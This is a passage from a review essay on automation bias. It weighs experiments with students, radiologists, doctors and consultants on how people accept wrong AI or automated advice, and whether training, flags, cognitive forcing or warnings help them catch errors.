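The experiment did not confirm one prediction, that more students would accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, as they should if a good record makes people careless. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that carelessness grew over two hours.

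Other experiments confirm that trust poorly predicts what people do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) found only a modest correlation between how much people trusted an automated aid and how often they followed it. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people learned immediately whether each of their answers was right while the reliability of their automation changed. Their trust fell and did not follow the changes in reliability.

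According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), earlier research found that after automation failed, trust fell further among people who believe that it works either perfectly or not at all. A planted error could therefore lead one employee to check more and convince another that the system is useless.

### Warnings and first-hand experience

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems to contradict the Berlin training experiments, even though Manzey worked on both.

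Separating the kinds of training resolves most of the contradiction. In 2001, Mosier's group tested professional crews, some of whom received an explanation of automation bias and some of whom saw display prompts to verify automated information. Neither helped. In the Berlin experiments, every student was warned about failures and told to cross-check. Some students met no failures during practice, so they had the warning without the experience, and four-fifths of them missed the first silent failure.

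Exposing students to failures reduced their errors, but some exposed students still missed silent faults or accepted wrong diagnoses, and practice with one type of failure did not help with the other. An employer can accept both that training will not eliminate automation bias and that first-hand experience of failures reduces some of the errors it causes.

The review's statement still seems too broad about instructions. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues found that training students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that performance improved substantially when the instructions explained simple features of how the algorithm worked. Showing people the system's confidence on each trial did not help. Telling people where a system goes wrong may be more useful than telling them that it sometimes does, because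 they then know where to look for errors.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known extension of this simulator research to AI is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

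The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The last column applies d′, the measure of discrimination, to those figures.

| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Lowest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

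The d′ values are minimums because radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion could still have chosen another wrong rating, which would be counted as accepting the suggestion. If every mistake did come from accepting a wrong suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions as often as right ones. All three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions, so they did not always copy the AI. Experience seems to have helped radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because the very experienced group rejected more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones.

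These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a later experiment in another field, did include unaided readings. Nine doctors looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked healthy arteries. Inexperienced doctors called 63% of those scans unremarkable when reading alone but only 23% with the false markings. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced doctors and stayed at 63% among the very experienced.

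The very experienced doctors were therefore misled by none of the false markings, whereas their counterparts in Dratsch's experiment were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. A mark on an artery directs the doctor to one place, which an expert can recognise as harmless, while a BI-RADS suggestion is a judgement about the whole image. But each percentage in the aneurysm study comes from only 30 readings, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible doctor could change the result.

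People who follow an AI's suggestion may have re-examined the evidence first. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. Those who changed a rating sometimes said that the AI had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence in a rating mostly gave trust as the reason. An experiment that counts only changed answers would miss this change in confidence, even though a more confident doctor may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

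Researchers also have to decide what counts as bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counted a trainee's answer as biased only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This is stricter than counting every wrong answer, but it still includes wrong answers that trainees would have given without the AI.

Warnings have done little better with doctors than with students. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) describes one study that explained the AI's suggestions to radiologists and another that encouraged a positive or negative attitude to AI beforehand. Neither approach did much to reduce the influence of wrong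 suggestions. A senior radiologist who advised the researchers said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust AI because of it. Those experiences were a kind of unplanned failure exposure, and the radiologists may have learned about faults that newer systems no longer have.

### From the simulator to the office

The samples were small, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The 80% of students who missed the first silent failure were probably 8 out of 10, and the 18% were 2 out of 11. These results are compatible with true rates of about 44% to 97% and 2% to 52%, respectively. Even within the Berlin laboratory, with nearly the same task, the share of people who accepted the first wrong diagnosis they saw ranged from about 20% to over 70%. An employer can conclude that practice with failures helps, but not that it will cut missed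 errors by three-quarters.

The use of students is a smaller problem than it seems. Manzey and colleagues tested engineering students who had spent hours learning the system and who resembled the people who operate such systems. Pilots and radiologists made the same kinds of error. But the students received a fixed fee, so missing a fault didn't reduce their pay. Professionals who could lose a client or a licence might check more, unless they face the pressure to accept output that the double-bind argument describes.

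The effects of long-term use are harder to simulate. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that take months or years to develop at work had to appear within hours in their laboratory. Students did not become more careless after two hours of correct diagnoses, but they might after two years. None of these training experiments followed people for longer than about a week, so they don't show how often employers should repeat the training. For breast imaging, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) says that direct evidence from actual workflows is still limited.

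The largest difference may be how easily a suspicion can be tested. In the Berlin simulator, a few clicks showed whether a diagnosis was right, so a suspicious student could become accurate with little effort. A consultant who suspects an AI-written market forecast may have no quick way to test it. If failure-exposure training makes that consultant more suspicious without providing a way to check, the consultant could reject more forecasts without getting better at telling good ones from bad, as with Reviewer B.

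A firm could test this on its own staff by letting reviewers practise on drafts with one type of planted error, such as invented citations. Some months later, it could give them some drafts with invented citations, some with misdescribed cases and some with no errors. If reviewers catch more of the invented citations but no more of the misdescribed cases, they have learned as narrowly as the students in Berlin. If they also send back more of the sound drafts, the training has made them stricter, and the firm would have to weigh those unnecessary returns against the errors they caught.

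## Trials of AI training with doctors and consultants

*AI-literacy training* teaches people what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to evaluate their output. It has to prepare people for many more kinds of error than the Berlin students faced. A trial with doctors in Pakistan and an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, tested how professionals deal with wrong answers after such training. Only the BCG experiment compared people with and without the training.

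### Trained doctors and planted errors

A group in Lahore tested whether doctors accept wrong advice from ChatGPT even after training in how to evaluate it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

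Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's registry entry, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three doctors marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

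Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 8.3 to 19.7 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group with errors.

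These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations given to the group with errors were sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound recommendations, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician. If the other 30% did as well as the doctors with unaltered advice, those who consulted it were right in about half of the cases with errors.

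So 20 hours of training were not enough to protect these doctors. The training may still have helped, but we can't tell from this trial because everyone in it had taken the course. If untrained doctors would also have chosen the right diagnosis in 62% of the cases with errors, the course did nothing against such errors. If untrained doctors would have been right in only 40% of those cases, the course prevented more than a third of the mistakes the doctors would have made without it.

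The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help that the doctors given planted errors missed, rather than harm from those errors.

Other trials with trained doctors have the same gap. All 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another trial by the Lahore group, tested a way of prompting doctors to check, and all 72 of its participants had AI training too.

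Comparing separate trials is a poor way to tell whether AI training helps doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, and that other recent work suggests larger benefits when AI-literacy training comes with the tool. But trials also differ in their doctors, cases and models, and any of these could explain the larger benefits.

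### Whether it matters that the bad advice came from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source, automated or not, misleads people. A doctor may also follow a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter.

The trial cannot show that doctors defer to ChatGPT more than they would to a person, because no group received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent, assured language of generative AI makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

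Following wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases and an adviser, human or machine, is right in 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the adviser is right and the doctor wrong in 22.5% of cases, while the doctor is right and the adviser wrong in only 7.5%. A doctor who has no way to check does best to follow the adviser whenever they disagree, even though this means giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in 7.5% of cases.

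This defence is weaker for the Lahore doctors, who had reference sources to check against and about 12 minutes per case. The researchers had also chosen errors that trained doctors should be able to spot. But the doctors may have reasonably assumed that ChatGPT was right far more than half the time.

The objection that a colleague's advice would have misled doctors just as much affects a hospital's choice of remedy more than the size of the risk. The wrong treatment is just as bad for the patient whoever suggested it, and an AI system can give advice on every case, which few colleagues have time to do. But if doctors defer to any confident adviser, lectures on how language models work will not address the cause. Practice in checking a proposed diagnosis against the patient's record would help whether the proposal came from ChatGPT or a consultant.

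### A business case built to mislead GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic business tasks to 758 junior BCG consultants in 2023. Some could use GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. The experiment included one group without AI and another without training.

About half of the consultants worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to advise the head of a fictional company which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. They were given a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but they also needed details from the interviews to interpret it correctly. GPT-4 chose the wrong brand if a consultant only pasted in the instructions and materials.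 Consultants could find the right one by using their own judgement or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through.

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
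| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 did worse than the group without it, and the differences were statistically significant. Unlike the Lahore result, this one measures harm, because the unaided group shows how well consultants could do without AI.

The coherence scores came from graders who did not know which brand was right. They judged how clear, persuasive and well supported each recommendation was, and preferred the AI-aided ones even when these were wrong. The published figures imply that wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 on average, while correct ones written without it scored 6. A manager who judged recommendations by how well they read would therefore tend to prefer the wrong ones written with GPT-4 to the correct ones written without it.

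General distrust of GPT-4 would also have led to worse work. The other half of the consultants developed ideas and marketing plans for a new shoe, a task that suited the model, and graders rated the work of those who used it about 30% higher than the work of those who didn't. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that the more consultants changed GPT-4's draft on this task, the lower their work tended to rank. The changes may not have caused the lower rankings, since weaker consultants may have made more of them. But the finding is a reason not to treat heavy editing as a sign of careful review.

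### Whether the overview made consultants worse

The overview was a 30-minute course. According to Candelon and colleagues, consultants heard about good practice in using GPT-4, saw that practice applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on a task they had just done without it. Those who were about to do the business case also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems. The course showed them an example of it failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such work.

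Candelon and colleagues write that consultants who took this course did considerably worse than those who used GPT-4 without taking it. They wonder whether the training made people overconfident, and add that the result does not mean all training is ineffective. In *Fortune*, McGlauflin (2023) presented overconfidence as the reason.

The evidence that training did harm is weaker than these accounts suggest. Of the 119 consultants with GPT-4 alone, 84 chose the right brand, compared with 75 of the 125 who also had the overview. Dell'Acqua and colleagues obtained p-values between 0.082 and 0.095 for this difference, depending on which background factors they controlled for. If the overview had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in 8 to 10% of such experiments, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

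A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the effect of the overview between a gain of 1 percentage point and a loss of 22. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points, the researchers would have needed about 300 consultants in each group. The overview probably did not help much on this case, since even at the favourable end of the range it would have prevented fewer than one in twenty of the wrong answers. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that training made performance worse.

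The evidence that the overview changed how people worked is firmer. Consultants given the overview as well as GPT-4 finished the business case nearly five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. The overview also slightly improved the quality of their work on the shoe tasks, from 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, which was also significant. Both results make sense if the overview mainly taught people to get more out of GPT-4. They would then rely on it more, which helps when the model is good at the task and hurts when it is not. In signal detection terms, their cut-off for accepting its answers would have become more lenient, the opposite of the stern warning's effect on Reviewer B.

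The practice at the end of the course may have contributed. Consultants tried GPT-4 on a problem they had already worked through. This could have helped expose its mistakes, but Candelon and colleagues don't mention anyone telling the consultants whether its answer was right. Someone who gets a confident, well-argued answer and no correction may come away more impressed with the AI than before.

Indifference probably doesn't explain the wrong answers. Consultants who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, unless they were in the bottom 5% of performers, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%. Consultants gained nothing by finishing early. But the penalty for a mistake was mild. About 28% of those who did the business case chose the wrong brand, so most of the people who got it wrong must have kept their recognition.

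Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that the effects may differ in jobs where people gain by working faster. The checking inequality implies that such workers would check less.

### Overrating ChatGPT after using it

A later experiment at BCG measured people's confidence in the system directly. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave consultants data-science tasks outside their usual skills. One group spent 15 to 20 minutes learning to prompt ChatGPT for technical problems, then used it for the tasks. The other group learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and worked without ChatGPT. The main analysis covers the 487 people who completed two tasks of up to 90 minutes each.

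Afterwards, everyone estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven unrelated problems. GPT-4 could not solve four of them, including finding the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. For each of those four, consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. For two of the three it could solve, the groups gave about the same estimates.

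After using ChatGPT, these consultants raised their estimates mainly for problems that GPT-4 would fail to solve, so they became worse at predicting which problems it could handle. A general increase in optimism should have raised their estimates as much for the problems it could solve. This result concerns their forecasts about the system rather than their judgements of its actual answers.

The result cannot be blamed on the training alone, because everyone who was trained also used ChatGPT. Up to three hours of its help with difficult work might impress people even if they had taken no course. To separate the effect of the training from that of using ChatGPT, Wiles and colleagues would have needed a group that used it without training.

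Consultants who had overrated GPT-4 before the experiment gained only slightly less from using it than the others did. Overall, the group with ChatGPT outscored the group without it by 49 percentage points on a coding task, 20 on a statistics task and 18 on a prediction task, even though the researchers had designed all three so that ChatGPT would give wrong answers on its own. The statistics task required participants to find faults in analysis plans of the kind AI produces.

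This seems to contradict the 2023 experiment, where an AI that got the case wrong made people less accurate. The results probably differ because of how well people could do the task alone. Most of the consultants in 2023 could solve the business case unaided, so bad advice could lead many of them away from the right answer. In 2024, more than 60% of participants had never written code or knew only the basics, and nobody in the group without ChatGPT got a perfect score on the coding task, so even flawed help was much better than none. An employer should therefore worry most about uncritical acceptance in work that its staff already do well.

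In a test without ChatGPT, consultants who had used it answered five technical questions no better than those who had not. Using ChatGPT therefore did not leave them better able to check technical work themselves, because someone who cannot work out a probability alone is less likely to notice when ChatGPT gets one wrong.

### Doctors who saw the results and still believed the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors correct a false impression of an AI system once they see how its advice turns out. They ran two experiments with 223 doctors, who averaged more than ten years of experience. They recruited the doctors through an online survey platform.

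Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new medicine and the other half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the medicine and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification made no difference to how well the medicine worked.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the medicine and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the medicine had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

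| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective medicine: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective medicine: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless medicine: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless medicine: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels, and after 60 patients they still believed them. This may be partly because their own decisions distorted the evidence. The average doctor gave the effective medicine to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who compared those figures would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from how many in each group got the medicine.

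That explanation does not work for the useless medicine, because about 70% of both types would recover whatever the doctor did. But doctors who treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients also saw more of them recover after treatment, about 16 compared with 8 of the others. If they counted successes and paid little attention to untreated patients who recovered, the medicine would seem to work, and to work better in patients the AI had picked out. The ratings fit this account, since doctors who gave the useless medicine more often also tended to rate it more highly.

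Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and medical training encourages people to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Deferring to the label was sensible at the start, but the final ratings are harder to defend because each doctor had by then seen the results for 60 patients.

No group worked without labels, so the experiments do not show how much the doctors would have overrated the useless medicine without them. People often believe a treatment works when most patients would get better without it. The experiments also give some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In an earlier study, members of the public followed the same kind of wrong labels, which the researchers had not presented as the work of an AI.

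In the first experiment, the doctors also completed a questionnaire about their attitude to AI and said how reliable they thought this system was. Neither measure predicted how closely they followed the labels. A course that makes staff voice more doubts about AI may therefore leave their decisions unchanged.

### Which course contents have evidence behind them

Instruction in prompting has the clearest benefit, which is better output. Consultants at BCG who were given an overview of prompting did slightly better work on tasks that suited GPT-4 but, if anything, did worse on the case where GPT-4 failed. None of these experiments shows that people who write better prompts are better at noticing wrong answers. An employer may have good reasons to teach prompting, but it should not count this as training in how to check AI output.

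There is little evidence that general warnings work. The BCG consultants were warned about the exact type of task they were about to do, with no visible benefit. They also saw someone else's example of GPT-4 failing, which was much like the explanation of automation bias that failed to help the airline crews. The Lahore syllabus went further by teaching critical evaluation, but the effect of that part is unknown because there was no untrained group for comparison.

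Teaching the known failures of each tool, task by task, is more promising because it shows people where to look. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) gives a detailed example, a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania on using AI to review academic literature. Students learn to match their checking to the way each tool fails. A general chatbot that writes references from memory gets 30 to 50% of the bibliographic details wrong, by Gogovi's estimate, so students check every reference. A tool that extracts information directly from stored papers makes far fewer mistakes, so they check a 25% sample. They must also be able to explain and defend every claim they submit, whatever part AI played in writing it.

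This directs checking to where errors are likely, but doesn't account for how serious they would be. Checking a 25% sample will expose a tool that is often wrong, but it will miss three out of four isolated errors. That may be acceptable in a student's reading list but not in a list of drug doses.

The evidence that the course works is weak. Students' reported confidence in their ability to detect invented content rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. But the consultants who used ChatGPT in 2024 became more confident about the system while their judgement of it got worse. Better support for this kind of teaching comes from the laboratory experiment in which people performed better after learning simple features of how an algorithm worked.

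Lessons about particular AI failures also go out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the next model may be able to do a task that GPT-4 could not. A consultant who learned in 2023 that AI cannot combine a spreadsheet with interview notes might now reject sound work. Employers would need to revise such lessons whenever they change models, ideally by testing the new model on their own past cases.

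Practice on errors with feedback has the best experimental support, but most of that support comes from the small failure-exposure experiments in Berlin. Medical schools have begun to try related exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. To find out whether the practice adds anything to the lecture, a school could randomly assign some students to the lecture alone and later give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

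The 223 doctors in the experiments learned the outcome for every patient, but nobody told them that the AI's classification was wrong, and few seem to have worked it out. This suggests that when trainees accept a planted error, trainers should tell them that the advice was wrong and which piece of evidence would have revealed it. Trainers should also tell trainees when they have rejected sound advice, or the exercise may teach them only to reject more.

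## Experiments on how AI output is reviewed

Trained reviewers still decide for themselves when to check AI output. An employer can also build checks into the work, for example by marking doubtful passages or by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded one. These procedures apply to everyone who does the work, including people who have forgotten their training, but they take time on every output, even though most outputs are right.

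### Flags on doubtful passages

The Lahore group found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled trained doctors, then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. One group of doctors saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues.

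The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

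Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The traffic light may have helped in two ways. It detects errors, so a doctor could benefit just by distrusting red recommendations. It may also prompt doctors to stop and think, whatever its colour. The trial can't separate these effects. A third group whose lights changed colour at random would help separate them, because any improvement in that group would have to come from the prompt to think.

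The researchers meant the first cue to remind doctors that ChatGPT is fallible. But half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so if the test score was around 90%, the cue made ChatGPT look far more reliable than it was on these cases. The light may therefore have produced most of the effect.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with right and wrong recommendations, and very different effects could produce it. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. If they made doctors doubt right advice and lowered scores by 5 points in those cases, they raised scores by about 20 points when the advice was wrong. In a hospital where 5% of recommendations are wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by just under 1 point and the second would lower it by almost 4. A hospital considering such a tool needs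 the two results separately.

The consultancy Accenture and researchers from MIT tested flags on office work. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, describes the experiment from the company's side in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. In it, 140 of the company's research staff had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries with the help of ChatGPT output.

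According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, orange marked statements that might be untrue, and purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. Blue text below the draft listed things in the prompt that were missing from the output.

| | No highlighting | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool marked | Nothing | Possible errors and omissions | Possible errors, omissions and matching text |
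| Errors and omissions found | Fewest | More | More |
| Time taken | Shortest | Not significantly longer | Longer |

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the experimenters' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports that some highlighting improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken. Full highlighting differed from medium only in its purple marks, which showed text that was probably right, and these seem to have added time for little benefit. An employer who adopts such a tool should probably have it mark only what needs attention.

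Neither Chakraborty nor Stackpole gives figures for the errors found or the time taken, so the size of the benefit is unclear. They also don't report whether staff deleted correct statements that the tool had marked orange. If many did, some of the improvement in catching errors came from deleting more text, whether or not it was correct.

After the experiment, staff who had seen highlighting were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of what errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors, but the staff may have answered accurately. The tool found the doubtful passages for them, so they had little reason to learn what errors look like, and they might do no better than before without it.

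### Answering before the AI does

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with a simulated AI, before ChatGPT was released. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a substitute with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. In a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

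Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence score. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The first row is approximate because it was calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
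|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Compared with working without the AI, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 points when people saw them at once and by 22 points with forcing, so forcing removed almost half of the harm. Overall accuracy was practically the same with and without forcing, because people also seem to have rejected a few more of the right suggestions.

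Forcing seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than just making them more reluctant to accept any suggestion. On these figures d′, the measure of discrimination, rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, though both values are low. On the measure that required people to get both the ingredient and its best replacement right, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

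The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to use the 30-second wait to form their own answer, but someone with a queue of messages might read email instead. A recorded answer at least shows that the person formed one.

Staff may not welcome forcing designs, which participants found more complex. People who liked a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so an employer who lets staff choose the review method they like most could end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

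*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that order matters to professionals. Its experiments on skin diagnosis involved 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

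But physicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation from a language model. Columbia's account does not give the size of the effect, or whether physicians deferred more to wrong suggestions than to right ones. More deference to right suggestions would have improved their diagnoses. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that experience protects doctors regardless of when they see the AI's suggestion.

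In some jobs, answering before seeing the AI's work takes little extra effort. A radiologist can record a finding before the AI's marks appear. A lawyer who had to write a whole contract first would gain nothing from the AI, so an employer would have to ask for less, such as a list of the clauses the contract must contain. The doctor whose patient asked about ibuprofen could answer "yes", "no" or "need to check" before the draft appeared. Many doctors would open the medication list before answering, because they would not yet have been reassured by a friendly, finished reply.

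An extra step before people see the AI's answer can also reduce how much they use it without improving their work. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 people on 60 multiple-choice questions in four subjects, with a button that showed a language model's answer. A short quiz first estimated each person's ability in each subject. In one group, anyone who seemed better than the model at a subject had to click a second button to see the model's answer, beside a message comparing their score with the model's.

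People in that group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to click twice. After reading that the model was weak in one subject, they may have assumed it was weak in others. The Berlin students had the opposite problem, since they learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. An employer who adds warnings to one kind of AI output should therefore check whether staff have stopped using good output of another kind.

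### Warnings and marks of uncertainty

Warnings are the cheapest of these measures. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a warning with two alternatives in an online experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often.

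A control group saw plain advice, and a second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw reasoning that pointed towards an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the final step.

On the logic questions, the reminder reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The highlighting and the unstated answer made people better at resisting bad advice, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often, though this could be due to chance. On the jars, none of the three helped people use good advice and ignore bad advice.

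Bo and colleagues measured that ability by dividing the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. This ratio can rise merely because people become stricter. Someone who follows 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad has a ratio of 1.5 and a d′ of about 0.5. If that person applied a stricter cut-off, with about the same d′, they might follow 36% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, which would raise the ratio to 1.8. The ratio therefore favours procedures that make people reject more advice, yet most of the procedures in this experiment did not significantly improve it.

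On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time at first and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always kept their first answer when it was right and taken the advice when that was right. None of the measures significantly changed people's final accuracy.

The reminder's success on the logic questions may not carry over to daily work. The whole experiment usually took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that appears every time. Participants could also check the advice by rereading the question, whereas a reminder would not give a doctor the information needed to check it, such as the patient's medication list. Everyone had already given their own answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment did not test how a reminder affects people who see the AI's draft first.

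Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But in another experiment they discuss, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

The probabilities used for highlighting concern the model's choice of words, so a low one may only mean that several wordings would have worked equally well. A model can also assign a high probability to every word of a false statement. Comparing text with databases and public information, as Accenture's tool did, is a better guide to whether a statement is true.

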